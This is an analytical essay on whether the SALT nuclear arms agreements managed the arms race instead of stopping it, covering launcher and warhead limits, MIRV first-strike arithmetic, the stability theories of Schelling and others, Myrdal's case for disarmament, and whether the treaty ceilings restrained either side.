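# Did arms control manage the arms race instead of stopping it? The critique of SALT and its application to frontier AI

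## What SALT limited and what its critics charged

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 as negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over the long-range nuclear weapons each side aimed at the other. SALT I, signed in 1972, consisted of a treaty on missile defence and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, was a treaty covering both missiles and bombers, but the US Senate never ratified it.

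The SALT talks were a form of arms control, in which rivals agree to restraints meant to make war less likely or less destructive, whether or not they reduce their weapons. Disarmament means reducing weapons, with the goal of eliminating them. SALT disappointed many people who wanted disarmament, and by 1979 some of them were arguing that the agreements had managed the arms race instead of stopping it. Critics who wanted a stronger American arsenal made a charge that sounded almost the same.

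### Launchers and warheads

A warhead is the nuclear explosive, and a delivery vehicle is the long-range missile or heavy bomber that carries it to a target. SALT mainly counted launchers, meaning the underground silos that housed most intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the submarine tubes that carried submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). It did not count bombers until SALT II.

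Launchers were a practical unit to limit because they were easier to count than warheads. Each government checked the other's compliance by its own means, chiefly satellites, and satellite photographs showed silos but not how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

By 1972 missiles often carried more than one warhead. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, puts several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target. The United States had 550 Minuteman III launchers, but their missiles carried three warheads each, for a total of 1,650. A country could therefore threaten several times as many targets without building new silos.

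MIRVs also changed how many missiles a first strike required. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile to destroy each enemy missile. In an interview recorded by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, a speaker recalled Washington's alarm in the late 1970s over a calculation that two Soviet warheads would reliably destroy one Minuteman and its three warheads. By that calculation, one ten-warhead missile could destroy five Minutemen and their fifteen warheads. The speaker objected that the calculation left out some 600 American missiles at sea.

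The SALT talks covered missile defence because it affected each side's ability to retaliate. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming warheads. If one side's defences worked, the other could no longer count on striking back, and its obvious remedy was to send more warheads than the defences could stop.

### From Helsinki to the breach of 1986

The SALT talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The Soviet Union had built up its missile force rapidly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, the Nixon administration based its decision to negotiate on the resulting parity.

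President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) covered offensive missiles. It barred the parties from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 and from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, and it held their submarine launchers to stated totals. Article IV permitted them to modernise and replace what they had, and no article limited warheads. The Soviet Union received the higher launcher totals to compensate for the American lead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy.

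Congress approved the agreement but asked that later ones hold the two countries to equal levels. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev accepted that principle at Vladivostok in November 1974, with a common ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron* (1986), Aaron, a Democratic foreign-policy official, said his party's reaction was that the two governments had stapled their existing defence plans together.

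In March 1977 Jimmy Carter's Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, went to Moscow and proposed significant reductions, which the Soviets rejected as inconsistent with the Vladivostok framework. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 kept that framework and called for a modest reduction in the ceiling by the end of 1981.

SALT II did limit warheads, though indirectly. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (The American Presidency Project) barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than that type had carried in flight tests. Each side could add one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten warheads. The treaty also set sub-limits on launchers for MIRVed missiles. To make these checkable, it counted any launcher of a type developed and tested for MIRVed missiles as MIRVed, whatever it actually held.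 Article X again permitted modernisation.

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate's leaders to delay the debate, and the Senate never voted on it. The treaty may have been failing already. Rowny, the general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, recalled that it had about 55 votes, well short of the two-thirds it needed, though he opposed the treaty.

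Each government nevertheless said it would observe the unratified treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan, who had called it "fatally flawed" in the 1980 campaign, continued the policy as president. On 26 May 1986, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied on nuclear policy, Reagan cited Soviet violations and declared that SALT standards would no longer govern American forces.

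The United States breached SALT II on 28 November 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II* reported that the 131st B-52 bomber with nuclear cruise missiles had become operational and that the Pentagon had retired nothing to make room for it. SALT II counted such bombers and MIRVed missiles under one sub-limit. The 57 senators called the move an open invitation to the Soviets to exceed several of their own limits, which suggests that the senators, at least, thought those limits still restrained Moscow.

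### Three versions of the charge

The Pentagon history reports a "central critique" of SALT II that its limits were ceilings that left room for more delivery vehicles, that it did not limit MIRV technology, and that the parties could modernise freely, so the agreements made the arms race worse. The summary is too sweeping on MIRVs, given the sub-limits and the caps on warheads per missile. The critique contains three claims of different strength, and each needs its own kind of proof.

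The mildest charge against SALT is that it did not reduce arsenals. Checking this requires counts from the beginning and the end that use the same unit. Der Spiegel's *Salt II* (1979) put American delivery systems at 1,710 when SALT I took effect and 2,058 in 1979. But 1,710 is exactly the sum of the 1,054 American ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles of 1972, so the earlier figure seems to omit bombers and the growth is probably an artefact. The number of American missile launchers did not change, but warheads rose from 6,000 to almost 11,000 in the magazine's figures. Supporters of the treaty did not dispute the trend. Senator Charles Mathias, arguing for ratification in 1978, said that American warheads had more than doubled since 1970.

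Arsenals that grew under an agreement might have grown faster without it, so growth alone does not show that the agreement failed to restrain anything. Weapons can also be removed while the total stays stable. *Arms Policy*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 1,200 missiles and launchers as it brought in newer ones. Because newer weapons replaced them, the dismantling is some evidence of restraint but no evidence of disarmament.

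A stronger claim is that SALT channelled the build-up, moving competition from what the agreements limited to what they left free. Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, warned in the Congressional Record in 1972 that past agreements had too often sped up the race in areas they did not cover. Proving channelling would require evidence of programmes that officials started or enlarged after a limit took effect, with budgets or memoranda showing that the limit was the reason. Growth in warheads or cruise missiles is not enough, because it could have had other causes. The American MIRV programme, for example, began before the talks.

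The most serious claim is that SALT helped to cause the build-up or made it legitimate. Governments might buy weapons they would otherwise have gone without, either to use as bargaining chips or to win votes for a treaty. A treaty might also make a large arsenal look responsible and so weaken opposition to that arsenal. Der Spiegel reported that George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the Vladivostok agreement protected the arms race from the disarmament lobby for the next ten years. Proving the claim would require records showing that weapons were traded for support, or that legislators dropped their objections because a treaty existed, as well as an estimate of what each side would have built without an agreement.

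The two camps disagreed most over that last estimate. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said in May 1979 that without the treaty the United States would need all its planned increases and many more (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves* presented the dispute in February 1979 as a dialogue between an aide to Carter and a disarmer. The aide cites intelligence estimates that the Soviets would have built hundreds more land-based missiles without the treaty. The disarmer doubts this, arguing that the Soviets already had enough for any purpose and would have feared provoking an American response. Neither could settle the question from the treaty's text, because the answer depended on Soviet intentions.

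### Doves and hawks

Three dovish senators threatened in 1979 to reject any SALT agreement that did not fundamentally limit the arms race: Democrats George McGovern of South Dakota and William Proxmire of Wisconsin, and Republican Mark Hatfield of Oregon. Hatfield offered an amendment for a freeze on strategic weapons. The Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* quotes an interview years later in which he said that SALT II had tried to limit the weapons of the time and had nothing to do with the technology behind the race. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal had argued that the superpowers were negotiating over the arms race with no intention of ending it.

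The Federation made the doves' case most fully. It said that doves were defending "a treaty they privately consider largely a sham", one that probably stopped hardly anything either side wanted to do. It also calculated that if both sides froze their warheads when the treaty ended and then cut them by 5 per cent a year, undoing the growth permitted since the talks began would take 23 years. A cut of 5 per cent a year compounds to about 69 per cent over that time, so the calculation assumes that warheads would roughly triple between 1972 and 1985. The calculation measures the growth that the agreements permitted, but the Federation did not show that the agreements had caused that growth.

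Its explanation was that leaders found it politically easiest to limit what they did not intend to do anyway, since this avoided a fight with their military and still let them claim progress. One remedy it proposed was to send the treaty back to the negotiators with instructions to try harder. Other scientists in the organisation publicly disagreed. Their letter, the Belfer Center's *Why Senate Should Ratify SALT II*, warned that failing to ratify the treaty would irreparably set back efforts to control the arms race.

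In the end, most doves used the charge to apply pressure. By September, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, was telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he supported the treaty. But he complained in *Foreign Relations Committee Urged to Shrink SALT II* (1979) that it restricted military characteristics only after they had saturated. McGovern secured a resolution that, by the Federation's account, required the administration to seek deep cuts in the next round, by a fixed percentage each year.

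The hawks' version came most forcefully from Jake Garn, a Utah Republican and the treaty's leading opponent in the Senate. In July 1979 he said in a televised debate that the pact legalised a new arms race, according to *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He added that Americans had heard in 1972 that SALT II would fix the faults of SALT I, and were now hearing that SALT III would fix those of SALT II. At the Senate hearings Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, asked Vance whether this was in fact an arms escalation treaty, and Vance said it was not.

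Garn objected that SALT favoured the Soviet Union. In a Hillsdale College speech, *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, Garn (1979) said that both countries had too many nuclear arms and that he would welcome very deep cuts if they were fair. He argued, however, that SALT I had raised the Soviets from inferiority to parity and that SALT II would give them superiority. His main example was the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Carter had asked for a limit of 150, the Soviets wanted 308, and the treaty allowed 308. At ten warheads each, that made 3,080 warheads on one type of missile, while the United States could have no heavy missiles. In a later interview, which Digital Commonwealth summarises, Garn said that SALT II failed as arms control because it limited launchers instead of warheads, a criticism Hatfield could also have made.

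The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made a similar argument in *SALT I Revisited* (1979), which held that Moscow had used SALT I to legitimise a build-up it had "already initiated". By the paper's own account, then, the agreement did not start the build-up. The paper's best evidence was a gap in the text, where the two sides had never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". In 1974 the Soviets began to replace a light missile, the SS-11, with the SS-19, which had over 60 per cent more volume.

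Hawks and doves also disagreed about what the United States had been doing in these years. The doves pointed to the growing number of warheads, while Garn pointed to a defence budget below 5 per cent of national product, an ICBM force stuck at 1,054 since 1967 and Carter's cancellation of the new B-1 bomber without asking the Soviets for anything in return. Both descriptions were largely accurate, since the same number of launchers was carrying more warheads. But they led the doves to want a freeze and then annual cuts on both sides, and Garn to want the treaty defeated, more money for weapons research and a faster start on the MX, a new ten-warhead missile.

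## Stability as the purpose of arms control, and the case for disarmament instead

Most critics of SALT, both hawks and doves, judged it by the weapons it left in place. About ten years earlier, the strategists whose ideas shaped the talks had proposed judging an agreement by whether it made either side less likely to start a war, which it could do without removing any missiles.

### The theory of 1960 and 1961

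A State Department panel led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer anticipated this idea in the early 1950s. It concluded that Soviet possession of the bomb had ruled out reliable international control, and recommended limiting the number and type of each side's nuclear weapons so that neither need fear a "sudden knock-out blow" (Gallagher 2019, *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*). Academics in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed this into a general theory at the end of the decade.

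In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the Harvard economist Schelling (2005) thought that recent weapons had themselves made war more likely, because they rewarded whoever attacked first and left leaders very little time to decide. A peaceful government might attack because it expected an attack, and its rival, seeing this, would have the same reason to hurry. Since both would lose by such a war, both had an interest in reducing the advantage of going first. Schelling argued that this interest did not depend on trust. He even thought that open distrust would help, because governments pretending to trust each other would find it harder to see what they had in common.

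Schelling advised building forces that could survive an attack and retaliate but were not much use for attacking first. Some of the consequences look perverse. A missile that could destroy a city but not a silo was preferable to a more accurate one, because it threatened punishment without giving either side a reason to strike early. Schelling compared the result to an exchange of hostages. Missile submarines might be good for both sides, and so might a bigger defence budget, if the money went on protecting missiles or on communications that made false alarms less dangerous. It was therefore an open question whether the two countries should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones.

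He also doubted that restraint always needed a treaty. In 1960 neither superpower seemed to be testing nuclear weapons, although they had signed nothing. Schelling counted this as arms control because each would probably resume if the other did. Such unwritten limits had to be simple. A halt to all tests would last longer than a selective one, because each side could more easily tell what the other was doing.

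Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that arms control should make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and lower the cost of preparing for it. The political scientist Robert Jervis looked back on their work thirty years later in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He quotes them as calling the advantage of striking first "the most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons". He also stresses how odd it seemed at the time to hold that good arms control and good military policy had largely the same objectives, when most people thought of disarmers and generals as opponents.

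The theory's two central terms are crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms race stability, in which neither side feels pressure to build because the other has built. Schelling illustrated how information affects arms race stability. In his example, each side feels safe as long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, both can stop at a modest level. A government that has to guess may build against an exaggerated figure, and its rival may then build in response.

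Hedley Bull, an Australian working in Britain, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes his definition of arms control as international restraint on armaments policy, whether on the level of weapons or on their character, deployment or use. Bull agreed that some kinds of weapons made a decision for war more likely than others. But he thought that arms races arose from political conflicts and subsided with them, and that no system of arms control would last unless political conditions favoured it. "There are no technical means of excluding the political factor," he wrote. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, describes the book as also incisively critical of proposals for world disarmament.

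### What MIRVs do to a first strike

An invented case shows why these writers cared more about the type of weapon than the number. Two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the attacker destroys, on average, 91 per cent of the silos it targets.

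| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 455 | 0 | 545 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 910 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 667 | 910 | 333 | 90 |
| 10 | 200 | 910 | 800 | 90 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker can cover only 500 silos and uses up its whole force. The victim still has 545 missiles, so the attacker would have done better to wait. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only two-thirds of its force to cover every silo, and it ends up with 333 missiles while the victim has 90. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, so in a crisis each has to weigh striking first and keeping 333 missiles against the risk of being struck first and left with 90.

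On these assumptions, a missile with *m* warheads destroys an average of 0.455 × *m* enemy missiles. An attacker therefore destroys more missiles than it uses, on average, if each of its missiles carries at least three warheads.

Cutting the forces does not remove the attacker's advantage. If both countries halve their forces of three-warhead missiles to 500 each, an attacker fires 334, destroys 455 and has 166 left against the victim's 45. The relative advantage is the same, and the victim has fewer missiles with which to retaliate. If both countries instead keep 1,000 missiles each and go back to one warhead per missile, the advantage disappears.

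The example omits submarines and bombers, and it assumes that the defender does not launch its missiles while the attack is on its way. Even in the three-warhead case, the surviving missiles carry 270 warheads, enough to destroy many cities. Jervis pointed out that a government that expects devastation from any all-out war has very little reason to strike first. The incentive exists only for leaders who care about having more weapons left than the enemy, and he thought it would matter mainly in a crisis, when war already seemed likely. Such leaders would have a second reason to strike early, because headquarters and communications are harder to protect than missiles.

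### Three purposes and three theories of war

Governments have also pursued arms control for purposes other than stability. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer (2018) distinguishes three purposes, including stability, and traces each to a different belief about why wars start. According to Maurer, people who seek stability blame certain weapons, especially those that favour the attacker. They want to limit accurate land-based missiles and missile defences but allow submarines, and they tend to treat a good agreement as permanent because they think the danger lies in the technology.

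Others blame wars on aggressive states and conclude that arms control should keep peaceful states ahead, a purpose Maurer calls advantage. A state can pursue it by imposing stricter limits on its rival, as the victors did on Germany at Versailles, or by proposing equal limits on a weapon that its rival builds better. Supporters of this approach expect to drop agreements when conditions change. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably identify dangerous states, or that nuclear superiority does much to deter them.

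Disarmers believe that wars come from interest groups that profit from preparing for them. In their view, arms manufacturers and military services lobby for confrontation and, over time, make the use of force seem normal to officials and the public. Disarmers want to reduce weapons partly to weaken those groups and free money for other uses. Many therefore accept small agreements if they can see them as steps in a longer programme. Their opponents reply that arms industries may grow out of political conflicts instead of causing them, and that disarming could remove the forces that deter an attack. Maurer finds the historical record mixed. The disarmament talks of the 1920s and 1930s did not prevent the Second World War, though disarmers can answer that those talks never went far enough to test disarmament.

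One government can hold several of these purposes at once. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in May 1969 that SALT might fix the strategic relationship so as to preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The stability theorists wanted something close to equality, not an edge, and the ABM Treaty later drew support from both camps. SALT was therefore never a clean test of the 1961 theory.

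### Myrdal's case for disarmament

Alva Myrdal directed Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and spent much of that time negotiating in Geneva. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, a paper she gave in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb, Myrdal (1967) began by objecting to the vocabulary. She argued that the measures under discussion did not deserve the word "disarmament", because none of them would reduce weapons. She also wanted to outlaw the term "arms control", since it implied that somebody would be doing the controlling. She used "freezing" or "non-armament" for what governments had achieved so far, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

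She favoured a freeze, provided that it applied to everyone. Four measures were on the agenda in Geneva. A non-proliferation treaty would freeze the number of nuclear states at five, and a complete test ban would freeze the quality of their weapons. An end to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads, would freeze the quantity. The fourth measure would freeze delivery systems and above all halt the deployment of ABMs. The nuclear states were actively promoting only the non-proliferation treaty, which was the one measure that required no sacrifice from them.

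Myrdal gave priority to the test ban. She argued that both superpowers already had more weapons than they could use, so they were competing over quality, and a ban on testing would hamper the race more than any other measure. It would also release tens of thousands of scientists and technicians for civilian work. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* says Sweden proposed the non-proliferation treaty, the test ban and the production cut-off as a single package, so that states giving up the option of nuclear weapons would get something in return. In 1966 Myrdal had asked why a commandment against carrying nuclear weapons should be valid only for some.

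Schelling had written about the danger two rivals posed to each other. Myrdal spoke for countries outside both alliances, which would suffer in a war they had no part in deciding. In their view, even a perfectly stable balance between Washington and Moscow left two governments dominating everyone else and able to destroy them. Myrdal feared that a non-proliferation treaty on its own would make that dominance worse.

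Her longer programme combined disarmament with political change, and she dismissed as artificial any scheme that separated the two. In the next phase the great powers would stop intervening in regional wars, while embargoes on arms sales and nuclear-free zones kept local conflicts from spreading. A more equal world economy would follow, using money and expertise released from weapons work. General disarmament under a reformed United Nations was the most distant goal. She did not expect these phases to come in strict order. Work on all of them could begin at once, and progress on one would make the others easier.

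By 1976 she was angrier. The Kirkus review of *The Game of Disarmament*, the book she published that year, reports that she held the superpowers equally responsible for the danger of nuclear war, although she thought the United States had started the build-up and sabotaged several chances to disarm. She also attacked NATO's plans for limited nuclear war, which would have destroyed Europe while, she believed, both superpowers hoped to keep their own territory safe. She described SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". Her remedies included a unilateral American gesture of disarmament to show good faith, binding controls on nuclear weapons and the abolition of chemical and biological ones.

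Her phrase fairly describes the Interim Agreement, which left warheads unlimited. But according to the review, she also argued that the two governments connived to keep the build-up going. The text of the agreement cannot establish that. Two governments that each hoped to get ahead, and each doubted that the other would accept a stricter limit, could have signed the same document without any shared wish to continue the arms race.

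Schelling had already answered the general case for disarmament. He conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world. But a disarmed world could rearm, and he thought the race might then be more violent, because small advantages count for more when arsenals are small. Fifty hidden missiles would be decisive against a country with none but would hardly matter to one with 1,000. He added that institutions good enough to abolish weapons permanently might also be good enough to prevent war without abolishing them.

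Schelling's first point is a serious objection to total disarmament, but a much weaker one to moderate cuts from arsenals of thousands of weapons. His second point is weaker because it doesn't account for risk accumulating over time. If, for illustration, stable deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure over fifty years would be about 40 per cent. An advocate of disarmament can therefore accept everything Schelling wrote about crises and still reject deterrence as a permanent arrangement.

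### Gallagher's objection to technical analysis

Nancy Gallagher, who ran a task force on ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty in the Clinton administration, supports arms control and does not argue for rapid disarmament. She argues that stability analysts present political beliefs as technical facts. An analyst can't judge whether a weapon is stabilising without making assumptions about what the adversary wants and what would deter him. Members of one school share these assumptions and so stop noticing them. Evidence seldom settles disputes over a foreign leader's intentions, and in her account the dominant assumptions have changed with politics more often than with new findings.

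She develops the point in a review in *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), by Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, writing that Americans who talked about stable deterrence meant two incompatible things. Some believed in assured destruction, the view that nobody will start a nuclear war as long as both sides can retaliate after any attack. Others believed in damage limitation. They thought Soviet leaders would run large risks for small gains, and that the United States needed superior forces at every level, including the ability to destroy Soviet missiles before launch.

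The two groups could agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about whether to ban MIRVs. Believers in assured destruction would consider the three-warhead case dangerous whichever country strikes first. Believers in damage limitation would want the United States to be the country with 333 missiles left, and would worry only if the Soviet Union could reach that position.

Gallagher thinks the technical approach also had political costs. In her account, SALT provoked a backlash instead of building momentum for deeper cuts. The backlash was led by the Committee on the Present Danger, which argued that Moscow was using the talks to lull the West. Reagan administration officials then used the vocabulary of strategic stability to argue for American superiority. Supporters of arms control had insisted the issues were technical, so opponents could raise technical objections that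 nobody could disprove and leave their own political motives unstated.

Her account of the two schools is persuasive, and it explains why one senator thought the treaty was too weak and another thought it was surrender. Her explanation of the backlash is harder to test. Jake Garn's objection to 308 heavy Soviet missiles was technical in form, but he also distrusted the Soviet Union, so a more openly political defence of SALT II might have met the same resistance. The invasion of Afghanistan would have hurt the treaty either way.

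### Whether the critics refute the theory

None of this overturns the basic reasoning about first strikes, some of which Myrdal used herself. In 1967 she supported limits on ABMs partly because they would avoid upsetting the existing balance of terror, and she feared that research might give one superpower a lead that ended mutual deterrence. But she rejected the idea that a stable balance was a good enough result. She saw it as a way to slow the arms race before the superpowers reversed it by disarming.

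Jervis's criticism comes closer to a refutation, because he questions whether the theory identifies the main cause of war. States usually fight for political objectives, he argues, and it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began. He also finds a gap in the usual reasoning, which compares the result of striking first with the result of striking second and leaves out how a government values continued peace. In symbols, let *F* be the value a government places on striking first, *S* the value of being struck first, *P* the value of peace, and *q* the probability it gives to an enemy attack if it waits. It should strike only if

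*F* > *qS* + (1 − *q*)*P*.

Suppose *F* is −90 and *S* is −100, so that striking first is disastrous but slightly better than being struck first. A government that is content with peace, with *P* at 0, would strike only if it thought an attack more than 90 per cent likely. If it expects peace to bring steady decline and puts *P* at −50, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. Diplomacy that makes peace more attractive can therefore reduce the danger even if the weapons stay the same, as Bull's remarks on politics would suggest.

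Too much stability can also make local wars more likely, because both sides may be readier to fight one if they feel certain it will never become nuclear. Schelling and Halperin recognised this danger and thought it could be worth accepting in return for a lower risk of all-out war. Maurer reports another objection, that weapons do not divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising ones. Schelling acknowledged this in 1960, when he warned that a satellite that gives reassuring warning of an attack one year might help an attacker find targets the next.

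These criticisms narrow the theory. It explains one way nuclear war could start and how the design of forces affects that danger. It does not show that this is the most likely way, or that governments should be content once they have dealt with it.

### SALT by the theory's own standard

On offensive missiles, SALT did badly even by the test of stability. Every row of the table above complies with a limit of 1,000 launchers, the kind of limit that the Interim Agreement set. The agreement's ban on converting light silos into heavy ones helped somewhat, since larger missiles can carry more warheads. But an agreement based on stability theory would have given priority to limiting the number of warheads on each land-based missile over limiting the number of silos.

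SALT II limited the number of warheads per missile, but the limit was far too high to remove the incentive. Aiming two warheads at each American silo would have taken 211 of the 308 SS-18s the treaty allowed, leaving 97 unused. The American MX would have given Soviet planners a similar worry. According to Gallagher's review, supporters of assured destruction liked much in the SALT agreements but wished the negotiators had banned MIRVs and eliminated missile defences completely.

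Crisis stability did not collapse, mainly because an attack on silos would have missed the many American warheads on submarines and bombers. The agreements did not create that protection, though they left it in place.

The gap between theory and treaty arose partly in Washington. Gallagher argues that the hope of limiting damage in a nuclear war almost always drove American weapons programmes, whatever officials said about retaliation, and that this explains the strong resistance inside the government to banning MIRVs while the United States was ahead in them. If she is right, SALT's record on warheads is weak evidence against the theory of 1961, because the people who held that theory did not get their way. The record better supports Myrdal's suspicion that nuclear powers would give up only what they could easily do without. But Myrdal's own programme also depended on the American and Soviet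 governments. By 1976 they had agreed to limit ABMs, but they had accepted neither the complete test ban nor the end to fissile production that she had asked for in 1967.

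## Ceilings set at or above planned forces

Testing Myrdal's suspicion about what nuclear powers would give up requires comparing each SALT limit with the forces each country had and wanted. SALT set about a dozen numerical limits, and a limit that did not constrain the United States could still have constrained the Soviet Union.

### When a ceiling restrains

A ceiling restrains a country only if the country would otherwise have gone above it. Let *P* be the number of weapons it would have built without the agreement, and *C* the ceiling. The restraint *R* is then

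*R* = *P* − *C* if *P* is larger than *C*, and *R* = 0 if it is not.

A ceiling at or above the planned force, *P*, prevents no weapons. The formula leaves out the number of weapons a country has when it signs, although people on both sides of the SALT debate often quoted that number. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and accepts a limit of 1,200. If it would otherwise have had 1,500, the limit prevents 300 missiles, even though the country adds 200. Suppose instead that it accepts a limit of 900 and scraps 100 missiles. If it already planned to cut to 850, the limit prevents none.

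Nobody can observe *P* once an agreement is in force. Analysts infer it from published programmes, which the United States had and the Soviet Union mostly did not, or from what a country's factories could produce. Estimates based on factory capacity are high because governments rarely build all they can. How a government behaves near the ceiling is usually better evidence. A government that scraps serviceable weapons to make room for new ones, or stops deploying just below the ceiling, probably wanted more than the ceiling allowed.

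A ceiling can also insure against a larger buildup than expected. If *P* is equally likely to be 2,000, 2,300 or 2,900, its average is 2,400. A ceiling set at that average would prevent 500 weapons in the highest case and none in the other two, so its expected restraint is about 167 weapons.

The table compares the main launcher limits with forces and plans. The 1979 forces are those the two governments declared when they signed SALT II, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The Vladivostok figures come from *SALT Two* (1978), an assessment that Leon Sloss, a State Department official, wrote soon after the 1974 summit. Most of the later figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Taunting Pandora* (1984). Several totals are sums of the published numbers.

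| Limit | Ceiling | American forces | Soviet forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 1972 | US 1,054; USSR 1,618 | 1,054; no increase planned | 1,618; plans unknown |
| Submarine launchers, 1972 | US 710; USSR 950 | 656; no increase possible before 1978 | 740; over 1,000 projected for 1977 |
| Delivery vehicles, Vladivostok | 2,400 | 2,147 in 1975 | 2,548 in 1975 |
| MIRVed missiles, Vladivostok | 1,320 | 1,286 planned for 1986 | About 1,000 sought for 1979 |
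| Delivery vehicles, SALT II (end of 1981) | 2,250 | 2,283 in 1979 | 2,504 in 1979 |
| MIRVed missiles plus bombers with cruise missiles, SALT II | 1,320 | 1,049 in 1979; 1,313 planned for end of 1985 | 752 in 1979 |
| MIRVed missiles, SALT II | 1,200 | 1,046 in 1979; 1,214 planned for end of 1985 | 752 in 1979; 1,082 in 1984 |
| MIRVed ICBMs, SALT II | 820 | 550 in 1979; no increase planned | 608 in 1979; 818 in 1983 |
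| Heavy ICBMs, SALT II | US 0; USSR 308 | 0 | 308 |

### The freeze of 1972

Der Spiegel's claim that SALT I set ceilings neither side was even close to is wrong for launchers. The agreement limited each country to the ICBM silos it already had, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The protocol, reprinted in *1972 SALT I* (1972), allowed more submarine launchers than either side possessed, but every addition had to replace an older launcher, as the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains. The totals therefore could not rise above 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. In 1979, two years after the agreement expired, the United States had exactly 1,710 missile launchers and the Soviet Union had 2,348.

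The United States gave up nothing under the freeze. The American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972) acknowledged that the country had no active submarine missile programme beyond putting MIRVs on the Poseidon missile. Even with maximum acceleration, the next submarine could not have arrived until 1978 or 1979, after the five-year agreement expired.

The notes also conceded, on ICBMs, that "perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". They made a stronger case about submarines. Soviet yards were producing eight or nine a year, and at that rate the navy would have had 80 to 85 modern boats by 1977, against the 62 that the agreement allowed. The notes put the missiles on those boats at "more than 1000", which could be as little as 50 above the agreement's limit of 950. But the Yankee-class missile submarines of the time had 16 tubes each, so 80 of them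 would have carried 1,280 missiles, or 330 above the limit. Sloss doubted that the Soviets had any military reason to want many more than 950 missiles.

Soviet conduct suggests that the Soviets wanted more than the limit allowed, or at least found it inconvenient. By early 1976 they had to dismantle 51 older launchers to make room for new submarines, and fell behind on 41 of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to start no more sea trials of submarines with replacement missiles until they had.

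Most of the launchers the Soviet Union gave up in the 1970s were old. More than 200 of them were for the SS-7 and SS-8, early ICBMs that Sloss assumed would be gone by 1986. But it later dismantled ten Yankee submarines with 160 missiles, which the 1972 agreement classed as modern. The submarine limit was probably the only launcher total in the agreement that held either country below the number it wanted.

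### The Vladivostok debate

Ford and Kissinger said that the 1974 accord put a cap on the arms race. Critics answered that the cap was far too high. Doty (1975), in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, took a position between them. He thought the ceilings permitted most of the weapons then planned and would not constrain either side until it reached them. But he valued the accord for settling several disputes that had blocked any agreement, including whether to count American aircraft based in Europe, and for giving the two governments a framework for negotiating lower numbers.

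Sloss found that the limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles constrained American programmes "very little, if at all". The United States had decided in the late 1960s to add warheads instead of missiles. Its number of missile launchers had not changed for years, and its bomber force was shrinking. The Soviets would have had to remove about 150 delivery vehicles, but Sloss thought they too had turned from expanding their forces to modernising them.

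Some critics went further and argued that the ceiling would increase American forces. If the Soviets were allowed 2,400 delivery vehicles, they said, Washington would feel obliged to have 2,400 as well. Ford gave them some support. According to Der Spiegel, he came home saying America had a duty to build up to the agreed limits. The formula above leaves out this effect because it assumes that a ceiling at or above planned forces changes nothing.

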